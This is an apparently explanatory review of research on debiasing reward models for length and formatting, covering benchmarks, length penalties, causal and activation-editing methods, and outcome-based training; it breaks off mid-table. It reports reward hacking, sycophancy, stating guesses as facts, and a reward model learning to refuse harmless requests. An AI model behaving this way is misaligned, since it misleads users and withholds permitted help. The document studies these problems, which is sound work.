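Researchers mostly judge debiasing methods by two benchmarks. One, RewardBench, has 2,985 questions in four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better answer higher. Liu and colleagues object that people who build such benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model could then do well just by recognising the strong model's style.

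For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues therefore had the same model, GPT-4o, write both the right and the wrong answer to most of about 1,330 questions. They also prepared each answer in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per question, which fall into three groups:

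- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models in 2024, was right in 46.6% of the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing, so an elaborate style could easily outweigh a factual error.

The hard comparisons don't isolate presentation, though. In the chat category, the short answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed ones between 351 and 489, so a one-sentence right answer is often compared with a page-long wrong one. The wrong answer still shouldn't be preferred, but when it is, the cause may be its extra content as well as its style.

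RM-Bench also never compares two correct answers. A reward model that ignored style could score 100%, and so could one that put correctness first and then preferred the clearer of two correct answers. A high score on the hard comparisons therefore shows that correctness outweighs style, but not that style has no effect or that it shouldn't have one.

### Length penalties

The simplest remedy is to subtract something for length:

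Adjusted score = r(x, A) − α × length of A

Here r(x, A) is the original score of answer A to question x, and α sets the size of the penalty. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters lower the score by one point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point reduction lowers the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to about 27%.

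A fixed penalty treats every extra character alike. A more flexible method, locally weighted regression, estimates how the score tends to vary with length and subtracts that trend. On RM-Bench, the two methods had these effects on a small reward model called FsfairX:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
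| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

With the regression, the reward model gained 30 points on the hard comparisons but lost almost as much on the easy ones. It now does better when the right answer is the plainer one, so the correction has reversed the bias instead of removing it. Developers can cause the same reversal by choosing training data to discourage long answers. *One Bias After Another* reports that some reward models trained this way prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

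### Style control on a leaderboard

A leaderboard can make a similar correction without changing any model. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry regression turns the votes into a strength for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisation behind the leaderboard added style to that regression:

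P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, in length, headings, bold type or lists, and each γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning votes. The difference in length, for example, is

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

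which LMSYS then rescales so that it can compare the coefficients. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but they matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are equally strong, one extra unit of length on the rescaled measure raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists probably came from the length of the answers that contained them.

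The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, which estimates how they would do if their answers matched in style. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

Style control handles one kind of confounding fairly well. Every model has its own β, so the length coefficient doesn't simply reflect better models writing more. But on a particular question, the longer answer may be the one that includes a useful explanation. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Chen and colleagues add a similar caution about positive tone.

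LMSYS calls length a confounder, while acknowledging that the choice of confounders is partly a matter of interpretation. Length is often better described as a mediator, because a model writes a longer answer and either the length itself or the content it makes room for leads the user to vote for it. Style control removes this effect from the model's score whether the extra length helped the user or only impressed her.

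### Training on constructed pairs

A second approach is to change the examples from which the reward model learns. Srivastava and colleagues developed a method called Crome, which starts with about 60,000 pairs of answers with recorded preferences and adds new pairs in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that matter for a question, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers along one attribute at a time, making a preferred answer worse or a rejected one better. The better version counts as the winner.
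3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so each pair counts as a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model scored wrongly or without much confidence.

The rewritten pairs teach the reward model to respond to the named attributes. The ties teach it not to favour an irrelevant answer because it is long or neatly formatted. If d is the difference between the two scores, the penalty for a tied pair is

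−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by two points. The researchers don't need to list the spurious features in advance, because any two answers will differ in many of them.

With a reward model that reads both answers together, Crome's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds constructed pairs. The gain was 12.4 points for safety and 7.1 for reasoning. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures.) With the more common kind of reward model, which scores each answer separately, the overall gain was 2.0 points, and accuracy in the harder chat category was 3.3 points lower.

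Safety and reasoning questions depend mostly on content, so much of the gain may come from the rewritten pairs and not from ignoring style. The ties do seem to contribute, since the versions of Crome with ties did better than the version without them. Crome was also more accurate than RRM (72.7% compared with 64.7%) on a benchmark made of edits that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces around punctuation.

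### Separating quality from style inside the model

A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, then computes a score from that list. Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, tries to split the list into a causal part, which should hold whatever matters for the reward, and a non-causal part, which should hold the rest, such as length. It computes the score from only the causal part.

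Several terms in the training objective enforce the split. One penalises the causal part for carrying more information than it needs. Another requires the two parts together to reproduce the original list, so that training can't discard information. A second predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part alone, while the training adjusts the split to make those predictions inaccurate.

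These terms sort features by whether they help predict people's choices, and none of them refers to length or style. If people tend to choose longer answers, the terms favor putting length in the causal part, even if the extra length helped no one.

The results are better than we would expect from that argument. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and only 20% of the rejected ones, so the phrase predicted people's choices well. They then tested the models on answers to which they had sometimes added the phrase. Compared with training on unaltered data, training on the altered data lowered an ordinary reward model's average accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. Perhaps the limit on information kept the phrase out of the causal part.

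In mathematics, CausalRM's average score hardly changed with answer length. A language model trained against it got 74.0% of final answers right on familiar kinds of problem, compared with 67.8% for one trained against an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. This result is stronger evidence than agreement with people's choices because the researchers checked the answers. It shows that the method can improve correctness, but the experiment didn't test whether readers could understand the solutions.

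Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal more directly in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They sort answers into groups by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between groups. Ideally they would compare each answer with an otherwise identical one of a different length, but they point out that such an answer is very hard to create.

### Changing a finished reward model

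Retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation, so two teams edit the model's internal activity while it scores an answer. Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, suppresses five features they chose: length, number of paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks, and overlap with the words of the question. They use 500 examples to find the neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set each of those neurons to its median activity.

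The aim is to find what the scores would be if two answers were alike in all five respects. But fixing a neuron that tracks length is different from fixing length itself, because other neurons may also carry information about length and the fixed neuron may also carry information about something else.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) target formatting more narrowly. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove only the markup, leaving the words unchanged. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, to find the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the markup. They set those features to zero.

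The two methods changed accuracy on RM-Bench as follows, in percentage points:

| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM, on GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| CIRM, on FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| SteerRM, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.5 |

SteerRM's main result is a gain of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons. Part of the 5.1-point loss on the easy ones has the same cause as that gain, because a reward model that had been using formatting as a shortcut can no longer do so. The normal comparisons are the best check on whether the method damages the judgement of content, and the small loss there is reassuring. Even with SteerRM, the six models averaged only 53.5% on the hard comparisons, probably in part because the method does not correct for length.

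The sparse autoencoder appears to be essential. When Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers, overall accuracy fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, apparently because formatting and content are too entangled to separate with such a simple edit.

CIRM avoids large losses, but it doesn't remove much bias. FsfairX scored the longer answer higher in 63% of pairs both before and after the edit. The results for language models trained with CIRM were more encouraging. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers rose in three of four tests, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. But GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

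### The assumption behind the methods

These methods differ in their mechanics but rest on similar ideas about what makes an answer good. Srivastava and colleagues state theirs most precisely:

R* ⊥ SP(A) | Q, C(A)

R* is the true reward, or how good the answer really is. Q is the question and A is the answer. C(A) stands for the answer's causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, which determine its quality, and SP(A) stands for its spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, which don't. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar again means "given". So once someone knows the question and the causal attributes, they can't learn anything more about how good the answer is from the spurious ones.

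Suppose that R* is the chance that the reader succeeds, for instance by taking the right dose. Two versions of an instruction answer the same question and are equally factual and relevant, but one is laid out more clearly. Let u₁ be the chance that a reader understands the clear version and u₀ the chance that she understands the unclear one. Let s₁ be her chance of success if she understands and s₀ her chance if she doesn't. If layout matters only by affecting understanding, the difference in true reward is

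(u₁ − u₀) × (s₁ − s₀)

In an invented example, if 90% of readers understand one version and 60% understand the other, and 95% of those who understand succeed compared with 30% of those who don't, the success rates differ by 0.30 × 0.65, or 19.5 percentage points. Under the independence assumption, the difference should be zero because Q and C(A) are the same for both versions. It is zero only if layout doesn't affect understanding or understanding doesn't affect success.

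The first condition often fails. In the trial of medical abbreviations, spelling out the terms greatly improved comprehension without changing what they meant. There is less evidence on the second condition, because most experiments measure only comprehension. The redesigned medicine labels didn't clearly improve how consistently patients took their tablets as directed, but New York's redesigned summons reduced missed court dates.

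The assumption is reasonable when the outcome doesn't depend on a reader understanding the answer. If a program runs a piece of code, or a user needs only the final number from a calculation, a tidy layout adds nothing. Many tests of these methods use mathematics and code, where the assumption is safest. It is least safe when someone has to act on an explanation. It can also hold for one reader and fail for another, since an expert may understand both versions of an instruction equally well, but R* has no term for the reader.

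### A stronger version of the assumption

Yang et al. and Wang et al. go further than Crome's assumption by requiring the reward to be independent of the spurious attributes without first holding the causal attributes fixed. This independence can fail even if presentation has no effect on anyone.

Suppose 80% of long answers are correct and 40% of short ones are, because careful authors write more. A perfect reward model, giving 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, would average 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. Because its scores would vary with length, Wang and colleagues' penalty would push it away from the right scores. In the invented example of clear and unclear answers, requiring scores to be independent of clarity would rule out the 24-point gap that came from careful authors as well as the 10 points that clarity caused.

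Wang and colleagues also tested a version that compares lengths separately among preferred and rejected answers, which should reduce this problem to the extent that people prefer correct answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) makes a similar distinction for mathematical problems. In its data, long answers were correct less often, so part of the link between length and score reflected correctness, and only the rest was bias.

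### Can clarity count as a causal attribute?

A defender of Crome could reasonably reply that, in the example of the two instructions, clarity belongs in C(A) because it affects the outcome. The two versions then have different causal attributes, so the assumption doesn't require them to have the same reward. Srivastava and colleagues allow for this by acknowledging that changing a spurious attribute can also change a causal one, as when a table makes an answer clearer.

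The reply keeps the independence assumption true, but some methods based on it can still fail. Suppose a table helps readers only by making an answer clearer. The assumption holds because the table adds nothing once the answer's clarity is taken into account. But removing the table makes the answer less clear and so lowers its true reward. A reward model that ignored tables would therefore score the answer wrongly unless it could detect the clarity in some other way.

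The methods differ in whether they count clarity. Crome comes closest to doing so, because a language model chooses the causal attributes for each question. In one worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the chosen attributes are accuracy (weighted 0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). The last three mainly concern presentation and together receive 45% of the weight, although Srivastava and colleagues elsewhere list formatting and length as spurious.

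In this example, the language model made the answer's format worse by removing the table while keeping nearly all the words, so the reward model would learn to reward the table. To make the answer less clear, the language model deleted an example about forests and the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat. From that pair, the reward model would learn to reward explanations, which is useful but concerns content rather than wording.

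Crome's ties come from answers to unrelated questions, so a reward model can learn to give bullet points no credit in an irrelevant answer and still credit them in a relevant one. Crome can therefore preserve some credit for helpful presentation. But this is one example, and the attributes come from a language model's assessment of what matters, not from measurements of what helped readers. Tying an answer to a paraphrase of itself, which Srivastava and colleagues also tried, is riskier if one version is easier to understand.

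The other methods do less to account for clarity. A length penalty has no term for it. The regression behind style control doesn't have one either, so its coefficients for length and lists may include part of the value of clarity. CausalRM may keep clarity in its causal part if people tend to choose clear answers, but it could also keep a feature that only flatters people if they tend to choose answers with that feature.

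CIRM suppresses bold type and paragraph breaks, even though research on lessons suggests that such signals can help people remember the material. Suppressing overlap with the question has better support, because people in the Planorama experiment liked plans that repeated the question's words without clearly doing better with them. Shinoda and colleagues chose all five features because models are known to exploit them, or did so in the team's own experiments. That is evidence that the features affect scores, but it doesn't show whether they help readers.

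SteerRM treats an answer with its headings and lists removed as equivalent to the original because the words are the same. Sun and colleagues saw a possible drawback of this method when they suppressed the features they had found in one reward model in other reward models. In one of these, Tulu, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but it fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones and from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal ones, where formatting favors neither answer. They suggest that the edit may have removed signals that Tulu used to evaluate clarity or structure. None of the teams tested whether their corrected reward models still gave a higher score to whichever of two correct answers readers understood better.

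## Does removing those effects make models less helpful?

Removing those effects can make models less helpful. Some corrections for length lead reward models to reject good answers, although more careful methods usually lower scores on standard benchmarks only slightly. Those benchmarks don't measure what readers understand, so the effect on readers is unknown.

The main danger is overcorrection, where a reward model penalises a feature it used to favour or loses useful information along with the bias.

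### Long correct answers that lose

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they took two answers from a small language model, one correct (171 words on average) and one wrong (184 words). They then had the language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should score the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

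| Reward model | Preferred the short correct answer to the wrong one | Preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the familiar bias toward long answers. It couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct one when that was also the longer one. The four newer models tend to favor shorter answers. AllenAI's picked the wrong answer 44% of the time when the correct one was long, compared with 19% when it was short.

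The newer models' developers had curated their training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they didn't train the same model with and without the curated data. Some of the penalty may also be reasonable. They describe checking the original answers but not the expanded ones, which may contain new mistakes. Even a faultless 477-word solution to a school problem is probably worse for most readers than a 171-word one. That would justify scoring it below the short solution, but not below a wrong answer.

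The newer models also don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broader and more recent version of RewardBench, the scores they gave still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), though longer answers there may be better. Among 64 unedited answers to the same mathematics problem, their scores barely varied with length. So the evidence is only that they penalise heavy padding in mathematics.

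### Removing one direction

To correct the scores, Fein and colleagues edit the list of numbers, h, from which a reward model computes its score. They first find the direction in which h tends to move when a correct answer gets longer:

p = average h for long correct answers − average h for short correct answers

They rescale p to have length 1, then subtract the part of h that lies in that direction:

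h_new = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then p·h is 3, and removing the whole component (α = 1) leaves (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from h_new. This technique, called null-space projection, requires no retraining.

With the edit, AllenAI's model preferred the long correct answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. The two Skywork-Qwen models improved by 8 and 10 points, while Skywork-Llama's 2-point gain could be due to chance. The newer models' accuracy when the correct answer was short changed by less than a point. DeBERTa's accuracy when the correct answer was long fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it could not recognise a correct solution without its shortcut.

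The method aims to keep length from affecting the score when correctness is fixed, which is more sensible than making scores independent of length altogether. But two correct answers can differ in how well they explain. The instruction for the longer versions asked for more explanation and detail on each step, so the direction p may partly represent explanation. Removing it could take away credit for text that helps a pupil learn how to solve the problem.

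Removing those effects slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1% to 69.3%, though the statistical test was lenient because it was designed only to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

On open-ended requests, an automatic judge that adjusts for length preferred the new picks for four of the five models. The new picks from AllenAI's model won only 46% of comparisons against its old ones. That model had the largest penalty for padding in mathematics, so fixing a bias on one kind of question doesn't guarantee better choices on another.

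Fein and colleagues also tested an earlier correction that subtracts the overall trend between score and length. Across all the open-ended answers, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same mathematics problem, the correlation grew from 0.08 to 0.10, and the share of AllenAI's picks that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The overall trend mixes questions that need long answers with questions that don't, so a correction based on it can be wrong for a particular question.

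### Hedged answers

The same reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the rate at which it outscored an unhedged wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. When both answers to a school mathematics question were wrong, the newer models preferred the hedged one less than 6% of the time. A language model trained to score well on these reward models would probably learn to state its guesses as facts.

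Projecting out the direction for hedging almost eliminated the penalty and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged. Afterwards, the models mostly preferred direct wording on questions where they could identify the right answer and hedged wording where they couldn't, which is more useful than the original penalty.

Removing too much can destroy that useful reaction. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the label a reward model preferred matched whether it could identify the right answer. A higher correlation is better:

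| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Fully removing the effects doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. A developer can find the right strength of removal only by testing on questions with known answers, which many real requests don't have.

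The method failed on sycophancy. In mathematics, when AllenAI's model would otherwise have chosen wrongly, the method cut the rate at which it accepted a user's correct suggestion from 96.3% to 27.6%. It also raised the rate at which the model accepted a wrong suggestion, when it would otherwise have been right, from 75.6% to 88.7%.

### Changing the weight of each training example

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove bias by changing how much a reward model learns from each of its 74,508 training pairs. Their method, called patterning, has three steps:

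1. They train a reward model, Gemma 2 9B, in the ordinary way and estimate how giving each pair more weight would change its errors on RM-Bench.
2. They calculate weights that should make it do worse when the right answer has the more elaborate style (the easy comparisons) and better when the wrong answer does (the hard ones).
3. They retrain the model with those weights. About 5% of the weights come out negative, and for those pairs they reverse the recorded preference.

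Over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when the styles matched, and by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2.

These averages hide a serious loss on RM-Bench questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these questions is to answer rather than refuse. On the easy comparisons, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, barely better than guessing. It also fell from 92.2% to 75.4% when the styles matched, and that drop is harder to attribute to the loss of a shortcut.

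Wang and colleagues traced most of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. Patterning gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. It also reversed the preference in 27% of them, which taught the model that refusing was better. When the researchers reset these pairs' weights to 1, the 44-point loss shrank to 13 points and the gain on hard comparisons remained.

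This is the clearest sign that correcting for length can make a model less helpful. A language model trained against the faulty reward model would probably refuse more reasonable requests, though Wang and colleagues didn't train one. Setting separate goals for each type of question reduced the 44-point loss to 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 then fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

### Using length alone

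Wang and colleagues also checked whether they could have got the same results much more simply, by basing the weights only on the difference in word count between the two answers. In a single run, accuracy was:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

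The length-only version lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5 for patterning. It also reversed the bias, since it did much better when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

However, the comparison puts length-only correction at a disadvantage. The patterning weights are only weakly related to length (a correlation of −0.23). To make length account for all the variation in the length-only weights, the researchers scaled up its effect so much that, for most pairs, those weights depended on length about 19 times as strongly as the patterning weights do on average. They acknowledge that they didn't tune this version and that a weaker correction might work.

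The comparison also favours patterning because the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing patterning's settings. The ordinary model scored 74.0% in this run but averaged 77.4% in the main experiment, so small differences deserve little weight. The 9.4-point loss is too large to dismiss on that basis. It shows that a heavy-handed correction for length can lower the score substantially, but not that every simple correction does.

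### Filtering out formatted examples

Removing biased examples from the data seems safer than reweighting everything, but it can also appear to reduce accuracy. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) started with about 71,600 pairs of answers and added artificial pairs, about 2% of the data, in which the winner differed from the loser only in its bold type or list format. A reward model trained on all the data preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Without the artificial pairs, both figures were close to the ideal 50%, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points across the four categories of RewardBench.

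Li and colleagues conclude that simple filtering stops a reward model from learning robustly. This is questionable, because the model could learn nothing from the removed pairs except a false preference for formatting. The better answers in RewardBench may tend to have more formatting, which would have raised the biased model's score. The difference could also be chance variation between training runs, since the results are reported without error margins. In either case, the filtered model's lower scores would not mean that it was worse at recognising helpful answers.

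### Brevity rewards that punish correct answers

Even a mild preference for brevity can also lead training to push a model away from correct answers. To train a model to reason, *Think Twice* (2026) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer to the same question, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training pushes the model away from any answer that scores below the average for that question, so it discourages longer correct answers whenever the average is above 0.5.

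Suppose the model produces ten answers, of which four are short and correct, four are long and correct, and two are wrong. The average reward is 0.6, so training discourages the long correct answers, which earned only 0.5. In general this happens when

1 − λ < p[1 − λ(1 − q)]

where λ is the deduction for length, p is the share of answers that are correct, and q is the share of correct answers that are short. If λ and q are both 0.5, training punishes long correct answers whenever more than two thirds of the answers are correct. The proposed fix is to stop pushing the model away from any correct answer, while still rewarding the short ones.

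Other studies suggest that the design of a length penalty matters more than whether there is one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding one to a reward for correctness often makes models less accurate. But in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a reward for brevity that applied only to correct answers made responses shorter and more accurate.

Removing a bias from the reward may still leave the model biased. In one experiment in *Unlocking the Critic*, responses became 35% shorter with no correction for length and 34% longer with the full correction. The paper interprets both changes as the model exploiting the reward.

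In all these studies, length mostly means the length of a model's working. They show how a penalty can go wrong, but provide little evidence about how much explanation a reader needs.

### Corrections that cost little

Careful methods often do well on benchmarks. SteerRM and Crome, for example, slightly raised overall accuracy on their main tests. Li and colleagues went further and trained language models with their own method, DIR. It trains a small classifier to guess which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representation, and penalises the reward model when that representation makes the guess easy. They then measured average accuracy on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, reading and programming:

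| Reward used to train the language model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% |

DIR had the highest average score with both language models, while the fixed penalty lowered the average by about 2 points with one and hardly at all with the other. But some individual scores changed much more, and in opposite directions. For Llama 3.1, accuracy with the fixed penalty was much lower than with the ordinary reward model in school mathematics (76.0% compared with 84.6%) and much higher in reading comprehension (78.9% compared with 53.9%). Training on general requests is unlikely to change a model's ability to read by 25 points, so the scores may partly reflect whether it put its answers in the form the test required.

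Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a second small network to learn how scores typically vary with length. They then train the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that pattern. The overall accuracy of their two reward models hardly changed, but it shifted between two kinds of pair:

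| Reward model | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.9% → 69.1% | 47.6% → 66.4% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the losses in the first column don't show worse judgement, because a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% there. That is fair for pairs where length merely impressed people. But some people may have chosen the longer answer because it contained an explanation they needed, and we can't tell these cases apart from the figures.

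The paper lists this problem among its limitations, noting that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so their true preferences may depend on length. Outcomes may also depend on length, since the shortest consent form in the trial described earlier did not produce the best understanding.

Language models trained with the corrected reward models still did well. The Qwen version's answers were about 30% shorter than those of a version trained with the ordinary reward model, and it had a higher win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 (67.3% versus 61.7%). This suggests that much of the removed length was padding, at least in GPT-4's judgement.

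### What happens to readers

Both the apparent harms and the apparent successes come from tests that score correctness, agreement with recorded preferences or another model's approval. None of these tests measures what a reader understands or does.

The difference could be large. In the earlier invented example of two correct instructions, readers succeeded 19.5 percentage points more often with the clearer one. If an ordinary reward model always picked the clearer version and a corrected one picked at random, readers would succeed about 10 points less often with the corrected model. RM-Bench would not detect this, because it never compares two correct answers. It would also miss any benefit to readers from removing padding that made the important sentence hard to find.

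The obvious experiment is to train two copies of a language model, one against an ordinary reward model and the other against a corrected one, then randomly assign people to get answers from one copy and test what they understand or decide. A search of recent preprints found no such trial, but the search was not exhaustive.

The closest result comes from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which didn't compare corrected and ordinary reward models. In its experiment, people used a model's explanations to help them judge whether texts were by a human or an AI. They were right an estimated 63.7% of the time when the researchers had trained the explanations on human decisions, compared with 55.1% for the best alternative. This shows that researchers can measure how training a model affects people's decisions.

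A trial of debiasing would need roughly 2,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in accuracy, which is about the size of the effect in Google's trial of plain wording. This assumes each person answers one question. The trial would need fewer people if each answered several.

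## How can training keep the presentation that helps?

Developers can keep helpful presentation by rewarding a model for what readers do afterward, or by testing which features help before removing any. Several teams have tried alternatives to training on plain approval, with promising results in narrow tasks such as shopping advice, but few of the tests measured outcomes for real readers.

| Approach | What training rewards or changes | Tested on | Main weakness |
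|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | Good decisions by readers | Spotting AI-written posts | Needs thousands of human decisions |
| Hindsight feedback | Ratings given once consequences are known | Shopping and similar advice | Misses consequences that nobody shows the rater |
| Checkability training | Correct solutions that a weaker model can verify | School mathematics | Can make the model less accurate |
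| Feature preservation | Keeps the original mix of preferred features | Chat benchmarks | Also keeps features that only please people |
| Adjustable complexity | Lets readers choose a version | Science questions | Readers may choose badly |

### Rewarding good decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* shows what training on outcomes involves. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether a person or an AI had written a Reddit post. Each post came with hints about what to look for, but no verdict. The researchers trained a small network to predict q, the chance that someone who saw a given post and hints would decide correctly. They then trained a language model to write hints, with the reward

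max(1 + ln q, −5)

and small deductions for length and for drifting too far from the original model. The reward is about 0.9 when q is 90%, 0.3 when q is 50% and −1.3 when q is 10%, so hints that would mislead most people cost the model a lot.

With hints trained on an AI judge's preferences instead, people were right 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 63.7% with the other hints. Even when an AI had written the post, the judge chose hints that suggested a human author more than 83% of the time.

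The hints may work partly by revealing whether the model thinks a person or a machine wrote the text. One AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine wrote it, or as informal, emotive language, which suggests a person did. If readers are relying only on the model's opinion, they will be wrong whenever the model is.

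A developer can also reward something between approval and a decision. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) rewards an answer for the accuracy of the forecasts that a simulated reader makes from it. A hedge then increases the reward only if it makes those forecasts more accurate.

The results of training depend heavily on which measure it rewards. In *RephQA* (2025), rewarding a readability score made health answers simpler but often less accurate. One answer about cholesterol drugs still named statins but merged several other drug classes into a single vague sentence.

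### Feedback after the consequences

People usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making the outcome sound good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method meant to remove that incentive, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted, and the customer rates the chatbot only after seeing that result. The chatbot can influence the purchase but not the simulated facts about the product.

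Liang and colleagues scored each purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. They tested two versions of a small Llama model on 200 people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
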